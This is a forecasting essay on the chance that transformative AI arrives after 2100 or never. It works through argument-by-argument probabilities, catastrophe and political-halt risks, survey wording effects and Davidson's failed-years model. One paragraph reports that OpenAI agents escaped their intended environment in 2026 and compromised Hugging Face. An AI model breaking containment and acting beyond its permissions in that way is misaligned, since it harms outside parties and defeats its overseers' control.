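The panel's economic forecasts in February 2026 were nevertheless close to those Karger and colleagues collected. Perhaps its members think AI can be as important as agriculture without raising growth much by 2050. They may also have answered more boldly when asked to compare AI with great inventions than when shown a chart of past growth. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, counting only the 264 people who answered both times.

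It is too early to tell from economic data which of these views is right. American growth averaged 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025 and productivity grew by about 1% a year, neither of which is a sign of transformation. But Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that five large technology companies invested $448 billion in 2025, about 1.5% of American GDP, though not all of that was for AI or in the United States. Companies investing this much are betting that adoption will be faster than it was for electricity. AI may already be affecting young workers. In a 2025 study that Karger and colleagues also cite, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. But a Danish study found a similar decline that was largely unrelated to which firms had adopted AI, so other causes may be partly responsible.

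### From an argument to a probability

An argument contributes to the residual only if it is sound and if its conclusion would prevent transformative AI from arriving by 2100. A forecaster can estimate the two separately and multiply them:

contribution = s × a

Here s is her credence that the argument is sound, and a is her credence that, if it is sound, transformative AI will not arrive by 2100 as a result. The values in this table are rough judgments based on the evidence above, and readers can substitute their own.

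| Argument | Branch | s | a | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | Impossibility | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Complex systems | Impossibility | 3% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Learning is intractable | Extreme difficulty | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Skill and context | Extreme difficulty | 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Language models are not the path | Extreme difficulty | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Many requirements | Extreme difficulty | 20% | 30% | 6% |
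| Slow diffusion | Failure to transform the economy | 70% | 11% | 7.7% |

A forecaster can check s by applying the argument to something that already exists, as Guerzhoy did with ImageNet. If the same reasoning would rule out human brains or software that people use every day, at least one step must be wrong. To check a, the forecaster can replace the argument's own milestone with transformative AI and see whether the conclusion still follows. The result may depend heavily on which milestone is used. If Dreyfus is right about skill, for example, full automation of labor might have a 30% chance of failing to arrive by 2100, which would raise the contribution of his argument from 1.2% to 12%.

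Adding up the contributions within a branch overstates the total, because the arguments overlap. The idea that LeCun says is missing is also the first of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten requirements, so together the two arguments contribute less than their sum of 11%. If 3 of those percentage points are futures counted twice, the combined figure is 8%.

Each branch needs some allowance for reasons nobody has thought of yet, because a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it. The two impossibility arguments in the table contribute about 2%. Davidson gave 10% to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, and using that figure for transformative AI would attribute about 8 points to unknown reasons. This seems too much, given that human brains are physical objects that already do the work such AI would do. An allowance of 1 or 2 points is easier to defend and would put the impossibility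 branch at 3% or 4%.

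## Adding catastrophes and deliberate halts

A war, a pandemic or a treaty could stop engineers from ever building transformative AI, even if they had worked out how. Forecasts that assume undisrupted science or the fastest feasible progress leave out these possibilities, so anyone who starts from such a forecast has to add them separately.

### Which comes first

A catastrophe or halt adds to the residual only if it happens before transformative AI arrives. A nuclear war in 2080 can't delay AI that arrived in 2050. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. It also occurs in studies of cancer deaths, because a patient who dies in a car crash can no longer die of cancer.

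Let f(t) be the arrival density, the probability per year that AI would arrive at time t if nothing stopped development. Let S(t) be the probability that nothing has stopped development by then. The probability that AI arrives by 2100 is the integral of their product:

P = ∫ f(t) × S(t) dt, from 2026 to 2100

If the risk of a stop is the same every year, at h, then

S(t) = (1 − h)^(t − 2026)

A catastrophe or deliberate halt adds to the residual only if it happens before transformative AI would have arrived. If the risk of such a stop is 0.1% a year, the chance of one by 2100 is 1 − 0.999^74, or about 7%. But if AI would otherwise arrive in 2050, the chance of a stop in the 24 years before then is 1 − 0.999^24, or about 2.4%.

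Most forecasters spread their probability over many dates. The invented forecaster in this table has a residual of 12%, in line with the compute models, before she considers catastrophes and halts. The third column uses the middle year of each period.

| When AI would arrive | Probability | Chance of a stop before then | Points added to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2040 | 30% | 0.7% | 0.2 |
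| 2040–2060 | 30% | 2.4% | 0.7 |
| 2060–2100 | 28% | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| After 2100 or never | 12% | – | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.4 |

Her residual rises from 12% to 14.4%. The bottom row adds nothing because transformative AI would not have arrived by 2100 in those futures anyway, though a catastrophe could mean it never arrives instead of arriving after 2100.

This calculation assumes that the yearly risk doesn't depend on when AI would arrive. That is reasonable for asteroids but not for bans, since governments are most likely to ban a technology when it looks close and dangerous. An early arrival date therefore reduces the chance of a halt by less than the formula implies.

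### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Transformative AI never arrives if humanity dies out, or if civilisation collapses and the survivors never rebuild an industrial society. If they do rebuild one, the residual changes only if the delay pushes AI's arrival past 2100. For the same forecaster and the same 0.1% yearly risk, the effect depends on how long the interruption lasts, assuming that work then resumes where it stopped.

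| Length of the interruption | Arrivals that it pushes past 2100 | Points added to the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Those due after 2090 | 0.5 |
| 30 years | Those due after 2070 | 1.2 |
| 60 years | Those due after 2040 | 2.2 |
| Permanent | All | 2.4 |

History is only a partial guide to how long recovery would take. Japan's economy regained its pre-war output about ten years after 1945, but Japan could buy fuel and machines from countries the war had left intact. After a worldwide catastrophe there might be no such countries. But survivors would have books, crops and scrap metal, and would know what is possible, so they would not have to repeat the thousands of years between the first farms and the first steam engines. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors would probably rebuild industry, though he worried that they would find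 less coal near the surface than people did in the eighteenth century.

Advanced AI needs much more than a working industrial economy. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it relies on specialised suppliers in many countries. ChatGPT was released in 2022, 75 years after the first transistor was built in 1947. Survivors who lost all electronics and redeveloped them at the original pace would miss 2100 even if they began today. Textbooks and salvaged equipment would surely speed them up, but they would also have fewer people and more urgent needs. A collapse that deep would probably delay AI past 2100, but losing some factories and laboratories probably would not.

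Disasters can also compound each other. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that a nuclear war would leave the world less able to deal with any other threat, although he thinks total extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several disasters together.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances of catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) and extinction (a human population below 5,000). Hadshar compares the superforecasters' median estimates with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020).

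| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The superforecasters answered a separate question about all causes together, so their totals are higher than the sums of the rows. Ord's total also includes causes that the table omits. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts in the tournament gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, with medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction.

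Most catastrophes caused by AI come too late to count here, since an AI able to wipe out humanity would already be transformative. Removing AI from the superforecasters' total leaves

1 − (1 − 0.0905) / (1 − 0.0213) ≈ 7%

if the causes are independent. The same calculation leaves about 9% for the experts and 7% for Ord. These figures look alike but measure different things. Ord's existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, while a catastrophe in the tournament could leave more than seven billion people alive. For extinction from causes other than AI, the superforecasters' answers imply only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on whether one adds up the rows or starts from the total.

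Much of the disagreement concerns engineered pathogens, where Ord's figure is 330 times the superforecasters'. His definition and later date explain only part of the gap. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites critics who find Ord's estimate too high, and a 2017 analysis according to which extinction from such a pathogen is extremely unlikely but can't be ruled out. Ord meant his numbers to convey only the right order of magnitude.

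Forecasting records don't show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasters on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers. Those who did well gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-run risk than those who did badly. Superforecasters and experts both underrated AI progress, giving AI only a 2.3% and an 8.6% chance, respectively, of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But that mistake is weak evidence about the risk of pandemics or nuclear war.

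The residual depends partly on how many of these catastrophes would interrupt AI development for decades. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population and barely slowed science. The Second World War killed about 3% and helped bring about the first electronic computers. A full nuclear war could be much worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team of climate modellers who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight, and another team who expect less soot and milder effects. Even a milder war could destroy the few countries that make advanced chips.

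The superforecasters' 7% chance by 2100 corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.1%. In the earlier example, that gives a 2.4% chance that such a catastrophe happens before transformative AI that would otherwise have arrived this century. If a third of these catastrophes delay AI past 2100, they add 0.8 percentage points to the probability that it arrives after 2100 or never, with most of the increase going to "later". Ord's figure implies a slightly lower yearly risk, but because the damage is permanent, it adds nearly 2 points, almost all of them to "never". A fair range for the total is one to two points.

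### Catastrophes from AI that is not yet transformative

AI could also contribute to a disaster before it can replace a research department or transform the economy. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how armies might use it to fight more destructive wars, or how it might escalate a crisis. Biologists could use AI to make discoveries faster than governments can regulate them, which might help someone produce a dangerous pathogen.

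AI systems that act without permission could also cause a disaster. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in the summer of 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, but similar agents in a hospital network or a power grid could do more damage. But delaying AI past 2100 would take a far larger disaster than a blackout.

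The superforecasters apparently saw little danger of extinction from weaker AI. After the tournament, those who answered a follow-up survey put extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI had arrived by 2070. The same people's estimate without that assumption was 0.225%. If they gave AGI by 2070 a 22.5% chance, futures with AGI would account for all of the risk:

0.225 × 1% = 0.225%

They probably gave AGI by 2100 a higher chance than that, since the superforecasters as a whole put it at about 75%. That leaves no extinction risk for futures without AGI, although medians don't combine exactly and the answers don't cover disasters short of extinction.

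The estimates above already include wars and engineered pandemics, and some forecasters will have considered AI when making them. Adding a large separate figure for AI-assisted disasters would therefore count some of the risk twice. Raising the estimate for the century from 7% to 8% seems enough, and increases the catastrophe branch by about a seventh. Most of the extra risk should fall in the years just before transformative AI, when the systems that precede it are most capable.

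### How the question changes the answer

Small probabilities are very sensitive to how researchers ask for them. For comparison with the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the number X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing examples such as the lifetime risk of dying from lightning, 1 in 300,000. The median was now 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of

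0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) uses this result as evidence that wording can bias survey answers enormously. One of the institute's researchers replied that the problem is specific to measuring very low probabilities. That seems right, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has little room between 0% and 1% on a percentage scale, and may write 1% or 5% to mean "small". The examples in the second format included a 1-in-10-million event, which may have biased answers toward large values of X. The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

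Agreement between surveys is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a format. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) also reports a median estimate of 5% among Americans for the probability of human extinction this century. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities (2024) found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI alone, although the most common answer was about 1%. Adding any of these figures to the residual would be a mistake.

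Superforecasters use probabilities all the time, so the format should affect them less, and one of their answers can be checked against the geological record. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an analysis that used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 11,000 over 74 years. The superforecasters' estimate for such causes was 0.0043%, about 1 in 23,000, which is within that limit. They may have looked up the research, in which case the agreement at least shows that they used it. Estimates for engineered pathogens can't be checked this way because no similar record exists.

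Estimating the residual doesn't require much precision about very small risks. An extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 15 million both add less than a tenth of a percentage point. A forecaster can estimate the risk both as a percentage and as "1 in X". If she answers 5% and 1 in a million, she should treat her 5% as a way of saying "unlikely".

### What a halt until 2100 would take

To delay transformative AI until after 2100, a political halt that began now would have to last about 74 years. Governments would need to know that nobody was secretly training a forbidden system. The obvious method is to limit training compute and have inspectors monitor large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

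That becomes harder as algorithms improve. Suppose that a treaty bans any training run larger than today's largest, at about 10^27 FLOP. If the computation needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, as in recent estimates, ten years would bring 15 halvings, and anyone could match that system with

10^27 / 2^15 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

AlphaStar used three times as much computing power in 2019, at a cost of about $1 million. A ban would slow research, but even if the computing power needed halved only once every five years, the effect by 2100 would be almost the same. To enforce the ban, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, or governments would have to restrict research on algorithms, much of which needs only a few computers.

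Controlling chip production would help enforce a halt. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and a new one costs many billions of dollars, so a handful of governments could limit the supply for some years. But other countries would have time to build their own factories in the 74 years before 2100. Although existing chips would wear out, older designs would still be useful to anyone with better algorithms.

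Rivals would also have to keep their agreement through every change of government. The United States alone will hold 19 presidential elections from 2028 to 2100. If the agreement has a yearly chance q of breaking down, it lasts 74 years with probability (1 − q)^74. The last column of this table is for the earlier forecaster whose residual was 12%, if a worldwide halt is certain to begin shortly before AI would have arrived.

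| Yearly chance of breakdown | Chance of lasting 74 years | Points added to the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 57 |
| 3% | 10% | 27 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 7 |

Short-lived agreements add more points than the middle column might suggest, because a halt doesn't always need to last 74 years to delay AI past 2100. If AI would have arrived in 2090, a halt of just over ten years is enough.

Past restrictions on technology suggest that a 1% yearly breakdown rate is optimistic for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and nearly every country has joined. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing. Nuclear agreements have a better record. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the number of warheads at about 12,500, down from a peak of more than 70,000, and only nine countries have them. But he notes that key treaties, including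 New START between the United States and Russia, have not been renewed. These agreements limited nuclear weapons without ending them, and countries that already had them kept working on new designs.

Scientists have sometimes halted research before governments made them. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The work resumed within two years under safety rules. In 2024, another group of biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. That halt may last longer, since few people have much to gain from making mirror bacteria. AI would be much harder to halt because companies and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from it.

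### Pauses and politics in 2026

In 2026, AI companies themselves began to ask for a slower pace. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reports. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the open letter *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slowing AI development without giving up its goal. According to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* (2026), he wants independent auditors to examine companies' safety standards and governments to agree on common rules for AI development.

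Many researchers agree that AI development should be slower. In the 2025 survey that Tech Brew covered, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll wanted frontier development to slow down, according to Playtech. More than half favoured slowing or stopping in the survey that Sandle describes. This was probably the same poll, in which case somewhat more than 10% want a stop. They may want it to last only until researchers have solved particular safety problems.

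The public is at least as cautious. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it bad. In an AP-NORC poll a few days later, 64% said that AI was developing too fast. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (2026) describes a Politico poll in six Western countries. The share of respondents who said that AI was already good enough and preferred a pause to further development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. That answer comes closest to support for a long halt, because people who think AI is good enough may see no reason to restart. But a single poll answer is weak evidence that a halt would become law and last for generations.

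The American government has refused to slow AI development. President Trump opposes the idea because he fears that China would gain the advantage, Interfax reports, though only 45% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll were worried about losing such a race. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has joined the calls for a pause, but hardly any of the leading AI companies are in the European Union. A halt without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies. Trump's refusal makes a worldwide halt before 2029 unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about the 2040s, when voters may have seen much more of what AI can do.

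Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. The law would also permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, able to surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut it down. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal, as did 63% of Republicans. But the permanent ban might not prevent transformative AI. Once the regulator had set its rules, an obedient system that matched the best human scientists could be legal, and thousands of copies might be enough to transform the economy. The law would also bind only developers under American jurisdiction.

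A pause of a few years therefore has little effect on the residual, even if it succeeds. If every country stopped for five years, the forecaster's residual would rise by 3.5 points, because only arrivals otherwise due after 2095 would be delayed past 2100. With a 20% chance of such a pause, the increase is 0.7 points. A pause could have a larger indirect effect if the regulators and inspectors created for it later made a longer halt possible.

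The probability of a long halt is mostly a matter of judgment. Given the refusal in Washington and the absence of any agreed way to verify a ban, 10% seems reasonable for a worldwide halt that begins before transformative AI arrives and has a 3% yearly chance of breaking down. That adds

0.10 × 27 = 2.7 points

to the residual. With a 5% chance of a halt it would be about 1.4 points, and with 20% about 5. Nearly all of this is "later", because an agreement with a constant chance of breaking down eventually ends. For a halt to become "never", that chance would have to fall towards zero, perhaps because people had come to regard building such machines as unthinkable.

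## Combining the branches and updating the total as years pass

Because the branches overlap, a forecaster combining them has to avoid counting the same future twice. She can do this by taking the branches in a fixed order and estimating the probability of each one given that no earlier branch occurred.

### Building one number

A hypothetical forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. In 3 of them, nobody can ever build transformative AI. In another 7, it is possible but too hard to build before 2100, even if research is never interrupted. These 10 futures are consistent with the compute models' 10% to 15% chance of technical failure. In 3 of the remaining 90, capable machines arrive but don't change the world enough by 2100 to count as transformative. In 3 of the remaining 87, a catastrophe comes first, and in 4 of the remaining 84, a political halt delays transformative AI past 2100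 or stops it for good.

| Branch | Futures left | Share that fails here | Points of residual | Of which never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be built | 100 | 3.0% | 3 | 3 |
| Too hard before 2100 | 97 | 7.2% | 7 | 1 |
| Capable but not transformative | 90 | 3.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Catastrophe first | 87 | 3.4% | 3 | 1 |
| Halt | 84 | 4.8% | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | | 20 | 6 |

Transformative AI arrives by 2100 in the remaining 80 futures, so she puts the probability that it arrives later or never at 20%. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The evidence supports slightly lower probabilities than hers for a catastrophe (1% or 2%) and a halt (about 2.7%), and probably more than 3% for an economy that adapts slowly.

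The order of the branches affects their shares but not the total. A nuclear war in a world where transformative AI is impossible counts under "cannot be built" here, but would count under "catastrophe first" if she had started with that branch. She can add the shares because each branch covers only the futures left over from the earlier ones. If she had estimated two independent branches at 40% each and added them, she would have got 80%, when the chance that at least one happens is 64%. The mistake would be minor with branches as small as those in the table, since the five shares total just under 22%.

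A more serious mistake is to add a branch that the starting figure already includes.

| Starting figure | Branches it already includes | Branches to add |
|---|---|---|
| Compute models | Too hard, and impossibility if the modeller reserved something for it | Economy, catastrophe, halt |
| Survey forecasts of HLMI | Impossible, too hard | Economy, catastrophe, halt |
| Survey forecasts of full automation | All except the economy | Economy |
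| The 2026 expert panel on AGI | All except the economy | Economy |
| Samotsvety on transformative AI | All except catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The HLMI forecasts leave out halts because they assume undisrupted science, and a worldwide ban on AI research would presumably count as a disruption. Adding 3 points for catastrophe and 4 for a halt to the panel's 20% gives 27%, but the panelists could already have allowed for both. Only the economy branch is missing from the panel's figure, which leaves an 80% chance that AI arrives by 2100. If AI fails to transform the economy in 3.3% of those cases, that adds 0.80 × 3.3%, or about 2.6 points, and the probability that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100 is about 23%.

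### What an empty drawer shows

The total also has to change over time. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives a simple example with the same starting odds. A document is in one of a desk's eight drawers with 80% probability, and otherwise it is lost. The trick is to imagine two extra, locked drawers that hold lost documents. After n empty drawers, the chance that the document is in the desk at all is

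(8 − n) / (10 − n)

which is 7/9 after one drawer, 2/3 after four and 1/3 after seven. Meanwhile, the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises from 1/10 to 1/3. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied why people find this combination so hard to accept. The same problem comes up in police searches for missing hikers. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, describes how planners give some probability to a "residual hypothesis" that the person is outside the search area altogether. That probability should rise whenever a team comes back with nothing.

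### Davidson's model of failed years

In 2021 Davidson applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. In the basic version of his model, each year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI.

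The simplest estimate of the chance of AGI in the next year uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But when the field began in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is too high for so ambitious a project.

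Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", 1/X. He kept one imaginary success, which he called a virtual success, and in effect added X − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (X + n)

With more virtual successes, the estimate would fall more slowly as failures accumulate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), 100 failures lower a first-trial probability of 1/100 to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

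To choose X, he looked at how long comparable projects had taken, including technologies that whole scientific fields had set out to build, inventions that changed how people work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on 300 and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable. With X = 300, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years of effort and a 50% chance within 299.

The chance that all of the first n years fail is the product of the yearly chances of failure:

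S = (X − 1)/X × X/(X + 1) × … × (X + n − 2)/(X + n − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

S = (X − 1) / (X + n − 1)

Now suppose that the isolated person began with a weight w on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If it is impossible, n failures in a row are certain. If it is possible, they have probability S. By Bayes' rule, the weight on "impossible" after n failed years is

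w / (w + (1 − w)S)

Medical statisticians use the same structure for patients who may have been cured. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) describes the mixture cure model, in which one group of patients never relapses and everyone else eventually does, so the share without a relapse levels off above zero. With many patients and a long enough follow-up, researchers can see where it levels off. AI forecasters have only one history to observe, so they have to choose a value for w themselves.

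For X = 300, w = 20% and n = 64, the formula gives

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 299/363) ≈ 23%

and for X = 10 it gives

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 9/73) ≈ 67%

Both agree with Davidson's published table, as do the other values below.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% |
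| 1/20 | 23% | 52% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% |

The failure to develop AGI so far is strong evidence that it is impossible only for someone who expected it to arrive quickly. A higher first-trial probability can therefore lead to a lower forecast. If the initial probability that AGI is impossible is 20%, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives only 5.9%, because someone who started with 1/10 would by now have concluded that AGI is probably impossible. Davidson took such large updates as a reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

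For anyone who starts with X = 300, the years without success hardly change the probability that AGI is impossible. A starting weight of 10% on "impossible" becomes 12% by 2026, and would reach only 14% in 2100, after 144 years without success. Seventy years of failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that AGI can't be built, unless you think it should have taken only a decade or two.

If the starting weight w on "never" is zero, it stays at zero however many years pass without transformative AI, because w is the whole numerator of the updated probability. Forecasts built from gamma curves have this defect. Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a set of AGI forecasts and combined them into an 89% chance of AGI by 2100. The other 11% is all on arrival after 2100, and no number of years without AGI could move any of it to "never".

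### Why the model's totals are out of date

Davidson counted each calendar year as a trial in some versions of his model. In others, a trial was a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computation used for the largest system. Both were growing fast, so these versions fit more trials into the years to 2036 and raised the central estimate of the chance of AGI by then from 4% to 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computation. He then averaged over the versions, giving more weight to those in which the lack of AGI by 2020 was more probable.

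| | Low-end | Central | High-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Residual at 2100 | 95% | 80% | 65% |

The central residual of 80% is four times the expert panel's, and most of it is the probability that AGI arrives after 2100, not that it never arrives. In the calendar-year version with X = 300 and a 10% starting weight, the residual as of 2020 is 84%, with 12 percentage points for "never" and 72 for arrival after 2100. The share for late arrival is so large because the model's distribution has a very long tail. If AGI is possible, the model implies an 11% chance that it takes more than 2,500 years.

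The residual is this large because Davidson deliberately left out everything people have learned from AI itself, including what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how much computation AGI might need and what researchers expect. He wanted a starting point to which readers could add such evidence. He warned that this starting point would be of little use if the evidence was strong, just as nobody needs such a model to predict the next iPhone's release once the company has announced the date.

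In 2021 he listed scientific research, writing novels and running a company as tasks that AI was nowhere near doing as well as people, which was a reason to lower his near-term numbers. He suggested assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI, by his definition, did not arrive by then. The model's estimate for 2036 has therefore nearly halved, even though AI improved faster over those five years than most forecasters expected, because the model updates only on whether AGI has arrived.

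A reader in 2026 can still start from his 80% and add the missing evidence. To reach the panel's 20%, the odds against AGI by 2100 have to fall from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 4, so the evidence must be 16 times as likely if AGI will arrive this century as if it won't. Four independent observations that each favor arrival this century by 2 to 1 would be enough. Progress since 2021 might well amount to that, but test scores, coding speed and company revenue all reflect the same few systems, so they are far from independent. The formula is still useful, but the 5%, 20% and 35% are not current forecasts.

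### The panel's residual in 2050

The formula also works when the alternatives are "by 2100" and "after 2100 or never". For the 2026 panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, w is the residual of 20%, and S is the chance that an AGI due before 2100 hasn't arrived yet. The panel's conditional median was 2050, so S is 50% in that year:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 33%

By 2065 S has fallen to 25%, and the residual is

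0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 50%

| No AGI by the end of | Overall chance that it would have arrived | Updated residual |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 25% |
| 2050 | 40% | 33% |
| 2065 | 60% | 50% |
| 2080 | 69% | 64% |

The last row assumes the curve is straight between 2065 and 2100. As with the drawers, the short-term chance can rise while the long-term chance falls. The panel's curve gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, the chance for the following 15 years is 33%. After 2065 the curve flattens, and the chance for the next 15 years drops to about 21%. In Davidson's calendar-year model, the yearly chance falls from the start because he assumed nobody knows how many drawers there are.

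A forecaster who still quotes 20% in 2050 contradicts herself. Davidson shows why with a red button. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound and a 50% chance that each press has an even chance of making one. If he never revises those weights, he expects a sound with 25% probability at every press. Over three presses that comes to

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

yet he also says there is a 50% chance that the button will stay silent forever. He can't consistently believe both.

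Passing years shouldn't raise every branch equally, however, because people in 2050 will know whether a catastrophe or a halt has already happened. Suppose the invented forecaster expected transformative AI by 2050 in 40 of her 100 futures, and that 1 of her 3 catastrophe points and 2 of her 4 halt points came from events before 2050. If 2050 arrives with no transformative AI, catastrophe or halt, she can cross out those 43 futures. The residual makes up 17 of the remaining 57, so its share is about 30% instead of 33%. "Cannot be built" rises from 3 points to about 5 and "too hard" from 7 to about 12, while catastrophe and halt barely change, at about 3.5 each.

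If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2100, the only futures left in the table of 100 are the 20 in which it arrives later or never. It never arrives in 6 of those 20, so a forecaster using the table in 2100 should give a 30% chance that it never will.

### Progress before arrival

Forecasters can also lower the residual before transformative AI arrives. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, many people shortened their forecasts after the release of ChatGPT, which was not AGI. On a loose comparison, the superforecasters' residual for AGI also fell between 2022 and 2026, although the passing of those years without AGI should, by itself, have raised it.

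The two effects can be combined. By 2039, waiting alone raises the panel's residual to 25%. If the progress seen by then is twice as likely in futures where AGI arrives by 2100, the residual becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 2) ≈ 14%

which is lower than in 2026, even though AGI is still missing.

This treats the residual as a single block, but technical progress is mainly evidence against the two technical branches. Suppose that the invented forecaster sees progress three times as likely if the technology will be ready by 2100 as if it won't. She should divide the 10 points for "cannot be built" and "too hard" by three and leave the other 90 futures alone. The residual is then

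(3.3 + 10) / (3.3 + 90) ≈ 14%

If she had applied the factor of three to the whole residual, she would have got 8%. That is too low, because even perfect proof that the technology will be ready removes only the first 10 points, which leaves 10 / 90, or 11%. To get below 11%, she needs evidence about wars, politics or the economy. Progress may even raise the probability of the halt branch by making a ban more likely.

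People also disagree about how much a given result proves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median at the time was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI will take several more decades. A record score should shift Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's. Someone who thinks the score would be just as likely if AGI were a century away shouldn't change the residual at all.

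The rise in the panel's ratings of AI's importance bears mostly on the economy branch. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among experts who answered both times, the share who considered a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, the most likely outcome for 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Among all the experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their expected rating by more than one point on the ten-point scale, but 11% lowered it by as much.

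### What should move each branch

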